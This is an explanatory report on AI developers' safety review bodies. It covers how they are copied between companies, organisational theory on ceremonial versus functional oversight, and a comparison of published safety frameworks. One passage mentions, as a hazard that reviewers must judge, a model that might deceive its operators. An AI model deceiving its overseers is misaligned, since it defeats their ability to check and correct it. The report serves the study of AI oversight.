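# Copying Safety Review Bodies Between AI Developers, and Whether the Copies Still Work

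## What a safety review body does and how one gets copied

A safety review body is a group inside or attached to an AI developer that examines safety questions before or after the developer decides to train a model, use it internally or release it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each have several. The bodies differ in name and membership, but all are meant to find dangers that the people building a model have missed or played down, and to get them addressed before anyone is hurt.

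Many of these bodies look alike, partly because organisations copy them. A transplant is the copying of a review body, or of the rules that define it, from a source organisation to a receiving one. The form is the easiest part to copy. It consists of the name, the charter, the list of members, the meetings and the reports, and a company can reproduce it in a few weeks from public documents. The function is the protective effect that the body exists to have, such as finding hazards and changing or stopping unsafe decisions, and it may not come with the form. Sociologists use the term "isomorphism" for organisations in one field growing alike, and "decoupling" for the gap between a formal structure and what people do every day.

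### Five kinds of body and one release

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model that answers virology questions much better than its predecessor did. Real developers have safety review bodies with much the same powers as the one in this example.

The test results go first to an internal advisory group with members from several departments. The group reads the evaluation reports, judges how much danger remains once the safeguards are on, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group's recommendations range from approval to a request for more evaluation or stronger protections. In the imagined case, the group notices that the testers never let the model search the scientific literature while it answered, so it asks for two more weeks of testing.

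That request goes to a responsible executive, one named person who answers for the safety policy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The imagined executive must weigh the group's memo against a launch date and waiting customers. She grants one week instead of two and orders a stricter filter on virology questions.

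The board safety committee comes next. It consists of a few company or foundation directors who run no tests themselves, but see a summary and can ask for more. In some companies the board can also overturn management's decisions, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows. Here the directors ask why two weeks became one, accept the answer, and let the release go ahead.

An outside trust is a body of trustees who are separate from management and hold defined rights over the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The imagined trustees receive the risk report after management has approved it, and they ask for an outside opinion. Anthropic's trust also normally receives the report after management approves it, but the trust and the board must both give explicit approval when the case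 for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

The external auditor comes last, and the term covers two different jobs. Some auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic commissions this kind of review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Others test the models and safeguards themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to this second kind of review in late 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can get source code, training data and versions of a model saved partway through training, and can talk to the engineers responsible. The auditor in the example arrives four months after the release. He finds that the extra week of testing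 took place, that engineers loosened the filter two days after launch because it was turning away medical students, and that nobody told the advisory group.

Five bodies looked at this model. The executive and the directors could have stopped it, while the other three could advise, ask questions or report.

### Six requirements

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates an ethics board. It defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and groups the choices under responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The six requirements below rearrange this material and give more weight to what happens after the body makes a finding. The selection is this report's own, and someone else could reasonably choose differently.

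A body needs a *mandate*, a statement of what it may and must examine. Schuett and colleagues list six possible tasks, from advising directors and overseeing releases to receiving reports from whistleblowers. The weakest part is usually who decides what comes before the body. Axon, an American company that sells equipment to police forces, had an AI ethics board for about three years. The board was formally in good order, with members, fees and published annual reports. But in 2022 the company announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

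A safety review body needs *access to information*. An outside body knows only what is public and what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues note that managers can, sometimes innocently, leave things out, send them late, or bury the important page in a long document. They recommend that the body use several sources and cross-check them.

*Expertise* means enough technical, legal and ethical knowledge to find the flaws in a report, and enough time to read it. Axon's board had two official meetings a year. Members who meet that rarely can comment on a strategy, but they can hardly examine a set of model evaluations in detail.

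*Independence* is the freedom to give an unwelcome answer without being punished for it. It depends on who appoints the members, who can remove them and where the money comes from. Google's external AI council ended after one week in 2019, following protests over two of the company's appointees. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a body should choose its own later members, that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision, and that funding should be indirect. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that it funds several years ahead. Independence conflicts with access, though. Employees know the company from the inside, but they depend on it for their careers and management can dissolve their committee. Outsiders are freer but know less. A developer with both kinds of body gets some of each advantage, provided the members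 of the two bodies communicate.

*Stop authority* is the power to delay or block training, internal use or release, and it is rare. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions, and those decisions concerned content moderation. Even when a contract makes decisions binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores one is liability for breach. At OpenAI, leadership can decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". Members of an advisory body can still go to the directors, publish their view or resign, and any of these may be enough. An advisory body therefore doesn't need stop authority itself, but someone in the chain must have it and be willing to hear the advice.

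Finally, someone has to *follow up* by checking whether a finding changed anything. Schuett and colleagues come closest to covering this when they discuss how a board records its decisions and who can read them. In the invented release, follow-up failed. The group found a real gap and the executive ordered a safeguard, but two days after launch the safeguard was weaker than anyone on the review side knew.

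Schuett and colleagues write that "merely having an ethics board is not sufficient", and that most of the value comes from the members' willingness and ability to pursue the mission. They also suggest that other teams may test less thoroughly because they believe the board is doing it. If the board can only run a quick check, the company could end up less safe than it was without one. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it means that a copied board that does little real review could do harm.

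The six requirements also differ in how visible they are from outside. Anyone can read the charter to find the body's mandate and formal power to block, and a list of members gives some idea of their expertise. Access, independence under pressure and follow-up are harder to see because they happen in meetings and email threads. A company that copies another's documents will reproduce the first three far more easily than the last three.

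### How a structure travels

Some of what gets copied moves with staff who change employers. Schuett and colleagues mention reports that key employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic after disagreements over commercial strategy, so people who knew OpenAI's habits helped set up Anthropic. People also move into the review bodies. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He came back in September 2026 as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee. A person can bring knowledge that a charter leaves out, such as which question exposed the problem last time. This route is slow and depends on a few people.

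Copying from published policies is quicker. Most of what a developer makes public about its review bodies appears in or alongside its safety framework, the document that sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. Anthropic (2026) believes that risk governance should be "exportable" and presents its own policy as an example for other companies to draw on. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. However, a developer that copies from documents learns only what the other developer chose to write down.

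Joint pledges spread a structure to several companies at once. They prompt companies to publicize their review bodies, as OpenAI (2025) did when it listed its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee in an update on its voluntary commitments. Pledges can also lead companies to create new bodies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a document of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of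 the month, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

That is three of the five kinds of body, at six companies, in about four months. An official can tick off each item, but it is much harder to set a date by which an auditor must have found something and a company must have acted on it. Still, the pledge has had some substance in at least one case, since OpenAI linked its agreements with the four outside assessors, and the access that came with them, to the accord. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies have been planning a shared standards body without government oversight. If it begins work, the industry would have a single place to copy from.

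Laws require, or come close to requiring, that developers set up similar safety oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. It makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes", while the details of how the company makes deployment decisions remain in the older *Preparedness Framework*. Other developers covered by both regimes have good reason to produce similar documents and give someone similar oversight duties.

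Investors and stock exchanges are the remaining route. An investor who has seen a safety committee at one company can make one a condition of funding the next. American exchanges already require most listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and a rule on safety committees would work the same way. But Schuett and colleagues warn that new investors who care more about profit can gradually pull a company away from its safety aims. An investor who asks for a safety committee might also want the launch to go ahead on time.

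### Copying and independent invention

Two developers can have the same kind of body without either having copied the other. They may have arrived at the same solution independently, since somebody has to decide whether a model is ready, engineers are poor judges of their own work, and most organisations would give the decision to a committee. They may also have drawn on a common source. OpenAI acknowledges that its *Frontier Governance Framework* "draws on" the proposal for responsible scaling policies first introduced by METR. When Anthropic presented its first policy in 2023, it thanked the same group, then called ARC Evals, for the framework that had inspired it.

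An acknowledgement of this kind is the best evidence of copying. Without one, the useful clues are dates, known contact between the two organisations, and above all shared details that the problem doesn't require. Two companies might each think of an advisory committee, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd term of office and the same phrase in the charter by coincidence.

People who copy a structure may skip working out what it is for, which its inventors had to do, although inventors also create useless committees. Copying also makes agreement between companies weaker evidence that a design makes sense. If six developers independently settled on an advisory group, that would be six separate judgements in its favour, but if five of them copied the sixth, it is closer to one.

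### Reading a clean record

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour and results. This standard is fair but hard to apply to a review body, because the result everyone wants is that nothing goes wrong.

Take a hypothetical body that has reviewed 20 releases and blocked none. Suppose each release independently had a 10% chance of deserving a block, and a working body would catch every one that did. The chance that none of the 20 deserved a block is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so on these assumptions the clean record looks suspicious.

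When product teams know that a review body will reject a reckless proposal, they fix it beforehand or never submit it. If this deterrence cuts the chance of rejection to 2% per proposal, a working body has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of rejecting none of 20 proposals, while a body with no power is certain to reject none.

The clean record is some evidence that the body is powerless, but how much depends on how often a working body's reviews would not be clean, which an outsider doesn't know. Suppose an observer thinks the body is equally likely to be powerless or working, and that if it works, the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. After 20 clean reviews, the observer should raise the chance that the body is powerless from 50% to about 72%. That is weak support for a serious accusation, and it gives no reason to think the body works. Waiting for more reviews doesn't help much, because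 at the 2% rate it would take more than 100 clean reviews to be as unlikely as 20 are at the 10% rate.

A few blocks wouldn't settle the matter either, since a body can stop minor products and approve the important one. A tally of blocks also leaves out most of the useful things a review body might do. In the virology example, the advisory group won an extra week of testing and a new filter, but the tally would still be zero. Comparing each proposal before and after review, then checking some months later whether the changes were still in place, would be more informative. The company holds those records. It could also test the body directly by submitting a proposal with a planted flaw and seeing whether anyone catches it, much as airport security services send their own staff through checkpoints with a dummy weapon.

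## Theories of why copied structures keep or lose their function

If a company plants a flaw to test its own review body and the body misses it, the company holds written proof that the body doesn't work, which a regulator or court may later read. Without the test, everyone can go on assuming that the body works. Since the 1970s, some sociologists have argued that organisations often prefer not to check whether their structures work, and that they may do quite well without checking. Researchers who study how good practices spread are more hopeful about copying, but they disagree about how closely a copy should match the original.

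In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized AI developer reads the charter of a larger rival's advisory group and sets up its own, with the same name, mix of departments and rule that the group reviews every major release. The rival's group has won a delay or a stronger safeguard several times. The theories can be compared by asking what would have to be true for the copy to do the same.

### Structure as ceremony

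Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why there is so much formal structure, such as departments, job titles and written rules, if it coordinates work so badly. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, that decisions led to nothing, and that inspections were too vague to control anyone. These findings conflicted with the usual account, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, that organisations have formal structure because it coordinates complicated work, and that well-coordinated organisations outcompete others.

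Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt such structures to gain legitimacy. Modern society is full of ready-made ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths. By a myth they mean a rule that treats some arrangement as the technically correct way to reach a goal, and that people accept without checking whether the arrangement works, though it may well be true. An organisation that follows the rule looks responsible, which brings it money, staff and protection from blame, while one that ignores the rule looks negligent even if its results are good.

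"Institutionalized Organizations" argues that once laws, unions and public opinion had taken up safety at work, companies needed safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforced the signs. It makes a similar point about economic forecasts, which reassure investors even though nobody may read or believe them. If the plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts as evidence that they followed a prudent procedure. An AI developer could use the minutes of a safety review in the same way. After an accident, it could use them to show that qualified people had considered the risk, and the minutes would look much the same even if those people had received the test results only an hour before the meeting.

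Myths of this kind often start as a practice that worked in one setting. Someone writes the practice down as a general principle, and then laws, training and public opinion make it advantageous for others to adopt it. Powerful organisations also try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone else. Anthropic's wish for its risk governance to be "exportable" may be entirely public-spirited, but a developer whose practice becomes the standard has the advantage of already meeting it.

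Problems begin when a general rule doesn't fit the work it is applied to. Meyer and Rowan mention a compulsory curriculum that doesn't suit the pupils. In the invented case, the charter requires a review before every major release. That made sense at a rival that launches two models a year, but the copying developer changes its model every week, and none of the changes looks major. Borrowed rules can also conflict with each other, for instance if one pledge promises outside auditors wide access while a security policy limits who may see the model.

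A company in this position could refuse the rule, follow it rigidly, openly admit that it doesn't fit, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan argue that each option reduces the organisation's support or its ability to get work done. So organisations tend instead to keep the structure without making their work follow it, which is the original meaning of "decoupling".

"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how organizations separate their formal structure from their actual work. Managers delegate an activity to professionals and don't look closely at it. Goals shift from results to categories of activity, so that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Data on results disappear or become hard to see, and inspection continues only as a ritual. In a review body, the equivalent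 would be an annual report that counts the meetings held and the releases examined but doesn't record what anyone changed afterwards.

Such an organisation holds together through what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and politely overlook signs that they aren't. At the copying developer, the directors assume that the advisory group has studied the test results, the group assumes that the testers ran the right tests, and the testers assume that somebody senior will catch whatever they missed. None of them is lying, and checking would seem rude because an inspection suggests that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. Outsiders such as a board of trustees or a government agency make similar assumptions, because it is easier to accept a certificate than to examine the work behind it.

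Meyer and Rowan's article does not prove that copied safety committees are useless. It sets out its argument in six propositions and gives examples from schools, hospitals and firms, but it contains no measurements. Meyer and Rowan expressly take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are less effective overall, and they suggest that people who have publicly committed themselves may work harder behind the scenes to make things work.

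Their account of where decoupling should be worst is more useful for AI. They place organisations on a scale. At one end, outsiders can judge the product, and survival depends on efficiency. At the other, where they expect the most decoupling, nobody can judge the product easily, so survival depends on confidence. A government can inspect and ban a car, but it can't so easily discredit a high-school graduate. An organisation can also move along the scale, as American schools did when they went from specific training with strict tests of efficiency to broader services that end in a certificate.

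Some of a safety review body's judgments are much easier to check than others. If the advisory group approves a filter on virology questions, anyone with an account can try to get round it on the day of release, and a failure will be embarrassing. If the group concludes that the model won't deceive its operators in some rare situation, years may pass before anyone learns whether it was right. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, one committee could do real work on the filter but only ceremonial work on the rare catastrophe. That would serve the public poorly, because a safety review body exists largely to prevent such catastrophes.

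### Pressures towards sameness

Ceremony explains why an organisation might want a committee that it doesn't use, but it is less useful for explaining why so many organisations end up with the same committee. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) took up that question in *The iron cage revisited*. They argue that once organisations form a recognisable field, their managers' separate attempts to deal sensibly with uncertainty and constraint often make the organisations alike in structure, culture and output, even when nobody intends it.

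"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) distinguishes coercive, mimetic and normative pressure on organisations to become alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since a manager who can't tell what works may copy a respected competitor. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

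AI developers face all three pressures. California's transparency law and the European code of practice are coercive, and the White House accord is legally voluntary but hard for a large company to refuse in public. Mimetic pressure ought to be strong too. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesise that organisations grow more alike when they depend on central sources of resources, when their goals are ambiguous and their technology uncertain, and when their fields professionalise. "Acceptable risk" is a very vague goal, and AI developers can't fully predict how their systems will behave. Safety researchers bring normative pressure with them when they change employers.

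The kind of pressure a company is under probably affects what it copies, although the theory of isomorphism does not establish this. A company under legal pressure has a reason to build whatever the regulator can check, while one that imitates a rival must rely mostly on the rival's documents. Experienced recruits can bring knowledge that those documents leave out, but if the reviewers at every company come from the same profession, they may all overlook the same hazard.

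DiMaggio and Powell explain why organizations can become alike even when this doesn't improve their performance. Their theory gives no reason to think that a structure is ineffective because it is common. Six developers might have nearly identical advisory groups that all work well.

Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, in *Looking Like a State* (2013), make a harsher argument about state institutions, especially in poor countries with weak administrations. They adapted the term "isomorphic mimicry" from biology, where a harmless animal can gain protection by looking like a dangerous one. A government can pass a model procurement law and open an anti-corruption office while officials award contracts exactly as before. The reform satisfies donors, so they keep sending money and the pressure for real reform goes away.

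For the invented developer, mimicry is worse than wasteful. Before it had an advisory group, a worried investor or regulator could ask why nobody reviewed its releases. Now the developer can point to the group, so if the group does nothing, its existence makes it harder to get an effective one. The analogy has limits because an AI developer, unlike a ministry, may lose customers over a bad release and can go bankrupt. But customers leave mainly over failures they notice, so the risk of losing them puts little pressure on a committee whose main job is to prevent something that has never happened.

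### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan describe a gap between what an organisation documents and what its people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They argue that it has drawn attention away from means–ends decoupling, which is now more common and has larger consequences. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but the policy has little connection with the goal.

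In the invented case, if the charter requires a review before launch and the product team launches first, there is a gap between policy and practice. If the group meets on time, reads everything and runs all the tests in the framework, but the tests can't detect the dangerous behaviour, the gap is between means and ends: practice matches policy, but people are no safer. An auditor who checks procedures would catch the late review but pass the useless tests. Anthropic's yearly procedural review is therefore suited to finding gaps between policy and practice, while OpenAI's outside assessors have a better chance of finding gaps between means and ends.

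Bromley and Powell connect the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency. As outsiders check more, pretending to follow a policy becomes riskier, so organisations bring their practice into line with their policies, even where it is unclear whether the policies achieve anything. They also build systems to monitor and evaluate the activity. Bromley and Powell expect this to make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations reforming themselves, and draw resources away from core goals.

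At the copying developer, aimless reform might mean a subcommittee on evaluations, a new version of the safety framework every few months, and researchers who spend their weeks on documentation instead of looking for hazards. Each of these also has an innocent explanation. For example, a framework for a fast-changing technology should change often. Revisions would count as learning rather than aimless reform if they followed from something the company found out, such as a hazard that the old tests missed, and if someone later checked that the new version would have caught it.

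Efforts to make everyone comply with a standard may make it harder for the standard to achieve its goals. Frank Wijen describes this trade-off in an article on sustainability standards, to which *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responds. To ensure compliance, standard-setters use concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and shared best practices. But uniform rules work poorly where causes are tangled and local conditions differ, and they leave the people on the spot little room to use their judgement. For example, a rule that every AI developer must run the same twelve tests would be easy to enforce, but it might stop a good reviewer from spending the week on an additional test.

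Haack and Schoeneborn's title points to a difficulty with the wider usage. Decoupling began as an explanation of why organisations keep structures that don't guide their work. If the word covers every sincere policy that fails, it no longer explains much, because policies fail for many reasons. The distinction is still useful for a review body, whatever one calls it, because the remedies differ. Stricter enforcement helps when people ignore a good test, but not when they faithfully run a bad one. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) proposes a similar shift in research on corporate social responsibility, from whether companies carry out their programmes to how the programmes affect the environment and society.

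Gaps between policy and practice don't always involve pretence either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged without being planned. This is better evidence about motives than Meyer and Rowan's examples, although we can't infer from 17 large companies how common each motive is elsewhere.

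Loosening the virology filter in the earlier hypothetical release looks like muddling, since the engineers were only trying to help medical students. Threatening to punish them might have taught them to keep quiet about the next change. Automatically notifying the group whenever someone edits a safeguard would have done more good. If the head of product had planned all along to remove the filter after launch, the notice would still help, but someone would also need the authority to overrule him.

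### Transplants in law

Countries copy laws from one another much as companies copy charters, and there are enough countries to compare. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) used data from 49 countries to examine what determines the effectiveness of legal institutions, which they call legality. Economists had paid much attention to whether a country's law belongs to a legal family such as English common law or the French or German codes. Berkowitz and colleagues found that how a country first received its transplanted law mattered more than which family it came from.

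A foreign law can work in a new country if the country adapts it to local conditions, or if lawyers and citizens there already know the principles behind it. In either case, some people understand what the law is for and want to use it. Without them, courts apply an unfamiliar text to disputes it doesn't fit, and people settle their affairs some other way.

Applied to AI, the result suggests that how a developer adopts a copied structure matters more than whether it copies OpenAI or Anthropic. This is a large extrapolation, because the study concerns whole legal systems rather than single committees. Its sample of 49 countries is also small for separating causes, and the countries did not receive their laws at random. A country with capable courts and lawyers may have been better able to adapt a foreign code, and might have developed effective institutions under almost any code. The same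 doubt applies to companies, since a developer that takes care over its copied charter is probably careful about other things too.

A poor fit doesn't always make a transplant fail. *The Viability of Transplanted Law* (1997) examined how Kazakhstan received a foreign investment code that was alien to the country's culture and at odds with it. People accepted the code, although conventional theory, which treats law as a product of culture, implied that they would reject it. The article concludes that law also helps to shape culture. One case of acceptance doesn't establish that the code did its job, and investors who want to do business have an obvious reason to tolerate an unfamiliar law. Still, the case is a reason to be wary of the excuse that a review body "wouldn't suit our culture". A company that has never delayed a launch won't welcome a body with stop authority, but changing that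 habit may be the main reason to set one up.

### Exact copying and adaptation

Research on firms provides a case for copying without adaptation, although the legal evidence could suggest that copying works only when the receiver adapts what it copies. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) examines why good practices often fail to move even from one part of a firm to another, a difficulty he calls stickiness. This difficulty is surprising because the units have the same owner, no patent prevents copying, and an engineer at one site can telephone an engineer at another.

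One explanation for stickiness is that the source gains nothing by helping, or that the receivers resent being told how to work. Another is that both sides lack knowledge. The people who run a successful practice may not know which parts of it make it succeed, and the receivers may not know enough to recognise a good version. Safety review looks especially prone to this lack of knowledge. Suppose the rival's advisory group owes its success to a chair who phones the testers the night before each meeting and asks what worries them. The charter doesn't mention the calls, and the chair may think of them as small talk.

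*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) argues for copying exactly first and adapting later. Nobody can list the features that matter, so a working original contains knowledge that no manual does. A copier who tries to improve it at the start may remove something essential. Suppose the copying developer changes five features of the advisory group, and each has an independent 15% chance of being essential. The chance that all five changes are harmless is 0.85^5, or about 44%. Exact copying also makes a failure easier to diagnose, because any remaining difference from the original is a clue to the cause, whereas a copier who changed five features at once has to guess.

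This advice conflicts with the lesson from law. The same requirement to review every major release has a different effect at a company with two launches a year than at one with weekly updates. The rival's group may also depend on things outside its charter, such as a chief executive who usually accepts its advice, or directors who would ask questions if he didn't. A developer with a different chief executive can copy every word about the group and still get a weaker one.

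Deciding what to copy exactly resolves part of the conflict. The charter is a poor template, because Winter and Szulanski's argument concerns a working example. For a review body, that example includes who sees the test results, how many days before launch they see them, and what happens when the executive disagrees. On this view, a developer with weekly updates might have to drop the phrase "major release" from its charter to preserve the original practice, in which reviewers saw every change that could add a serious danger.

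Some of the remaining disagreement can be settled if a company copies a practice closely, gets it working and then adjusts it. But this assumes that the company can tell when the practice works. A restaurant chain that copies a successful branch will see the new branch's sales within weeks. An advisory group has no such figure, and a clean record is weak evidence that it works. Without some test of performance, such as the planted flaw, a company can't tell when to start adapting the practice or whether a change did harm.

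The remaining conflict is one of interest rather than theory, because the features a company most wants to adapt are usually the ones that constrain it most. Companies rarely conclude that local conditions call for a longer delay before launch. A sensible default would be to copy the most constraining features exactly, especially access to information and stop authority. Anyone who wants to weaken one would have to explain what it did in the original body and what will serve that purpose in the copy. The explanation could still be wrong, but a reviewer could check it later.

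In a study of practices that multinational companies pass to their subsidiaries, Tatiana Kostova and Kendall Roth (2002) distinguish implementing a practice from valuing it. Staff may do everything the head office asks without thinking it worthwhile, which is called ceremonial adoption. Staff may also see the point of a practice but lack the time or money to carry it out.

Believing in a practice matters more for some tasks than for others. A technician who thinks a checklist is silly will still find the open valve if he checks each one. But an advisory group member who thinks the review is silly can read the whole report, tick every box, and never wonder why the testers didn't let the model search the scientific literature. No charter can list all such questions in advance, so belief matters more to a review body than to most copied practices, and outsiders can hardly observe it.

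### How ceremony can become practice

A structure adopted for show can later begin to shape daily work, so the sceptics' account is too static if it implies otherwise. Two studies from 2010 describe this change happening once committed staff took up the structure. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country in *From Ritual to Reality*, and Tim Hallett studied an urban elementary school in *The Myth Incarnate*. Hallett calls this closing of the gap between formal structure and practice "recoupling".

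A copied advisory group could begin to do real review even if the developer's leaders never intended it to, because making the group look credible requires real experts, who may then change how the work is done. For example, the company might hire two respected safety researchers who didn't take the job for the sake of appearances. They would ask for the raw test results, and for better tests if the testers had none to give. They would hire assistants who think as they do. A product manager who used to send his slides the night before a meeting might start sending them a week early because the group's questions had embarrassed him last time.

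Meyer and Rowan allowed for this when they wrote that people who display confidence in a structure also commit themselves to making things work backstage. Public promises also help. On this view, even an insincere copy has some value, because an employee can point to its charter and ask why the company isn't following it.

The process can also run backwards. Committed reviewers who lack information or influence may resign, as most of Axon's ethics board did, and the company can replace them with people who object less. A public resignation may do some good, but it will probably leave the body more ceremonial than before. So committed staff are likely to make the difference only where they have enough power or allies to win some of the early arguments. Their success can also cause trouble. Hallett's subtitle puts "turmoil" next to recoupling, and people used to an unenforced rule would presumably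 be upset when somebody began to enforce it.

Two case studies can show that a ceremonial structure sometimes begins to function in practice, but they can't establish how often. Researchers who want to understand this change tend to study agencies where it happened, and less often those where nothing changed for ten years.

### Predictions that later evidence can test

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different daily practices. AI developers' published policies should therefore be more alike than their actual decisions. If the decisions are just as alike, either practice is less decoupled from policy than the sceptics suppose, or all the developers are decoupling the two in the same way. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether reviews change anything.

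The theories have different implications about timing, which can be tested statistically. If a structure spreads first because it solves a problem and later because everyone is expected to have it, late adopters should benefit less than early ones, a pattern that researchers have looked for in quality management. If structures adopted for show gradually come into real use, however, each copy should improve with age, regardless of when the organisation adopted it. The two effects can be hard to tell apart at any one time, because early adopters also have the oldest copies. A useful study would follow late adopters for several years to see whether they catch up.

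A cleaner test is to compare accident rates between places that carry out a copied safety practice and places that only claim to. The places that carry it out should have fewer accidents if the problem is policy–practice decoupling, but should do no better than the rest if it is means–ends decoupling. Audits of procedure can't distinguish these cases, but trials can if they record both what staff did and what happened to the people they were trying to protect.

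Winter and Szulanski's argument about exact copying implies that sites that stay close to a working original at first should outperform those that alter it immediately. Legal transplants suggest the opposite where local conditions differ greatly. A comparison of sites would have to record why each one changed the original, since a hospital that shortens a procedure to save money and one that rewrites it to suit its patients would both count as having adapted it.

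The hopeful theory is hard to disprove. AI developers' review bodies are only a few years old, so a defender can answer any poor result by saying that the body needs more time. That reply is reasonable once or twice. It would be more convincing if the developer had said in advance what should improve and by when, for example that within two years reviewers would get test results at least a week before launch, or would catch four out of five planted flaws.

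## What AI developers' published policies and pledges have in common

AI developers publish much of their formal structure, so anyone can check whether it is as similar as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. The companies agreed far more about which abilities make a model dangerous than about who inside the company may object to releasing one.

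### From one policy to twelve

The safety framework began in 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) proposed that developers commit to precautions before a model needs them. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, the developer must hold the model back until stronger filters and tighter security are in place. Developers call the level of ability that triggers these precautions a capability threshold.

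Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Those were the only three policies available when METR first compared them in August 2024, although sixteen companies had agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul that May. Four more companies joined the agreement later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, the start-up Magic, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates.

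Twelve of the twenty companies that promised at an international summit to publish a safety framework had done so within about a year and a half. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six that had promised a framework and published none, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

METR breaks the policies into nine elements and counts how many companies include each. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven explain how they will protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The less demanding promises seem to have spread most widely, but a small developer may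 have left out a halting rule because it didn't expect to build anything dangerous enough to need one.

### Borrowing on the record and by inference

Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged help from ARC Evals. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, helped write G42's framework.

In the remaining cases, the evidence of copying is similarity between the policies, and some similarities are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for deciding which risks to track, and according to Stelling and colleagues these include whether a risk is "net new" and whether its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A policy on AI risk doesn't have to use those words, so one company probably took them from the other, or both took them from someone else. Anthropic and G42 both say they will solicit outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments",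 and both let staff report non-compliance anonymously. Anthropic had a policy first, so G42 or its advisers may well have worked from it.

The thresholds for biological weapons are also similar. OpenAI's policy has one level for a model that helps a novice make a known weapon, and a higher one for a model that helps an expert make a new one. Magic's and Microsoft's policies use the same two cases, and G42's and Meta's use similar ones. This is weaker evidence of copying than a shared phrase, because anyone who thought briefly about the problem might arrive at the same two cases. A shared title is even weaker evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the words are so general that the companies could easily have chosen them separately.

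On this evidence, the general design came from one proposal, and some of the wording passed between companies. The documents don't show how much each company worked out for itself.

### Scoring the documents

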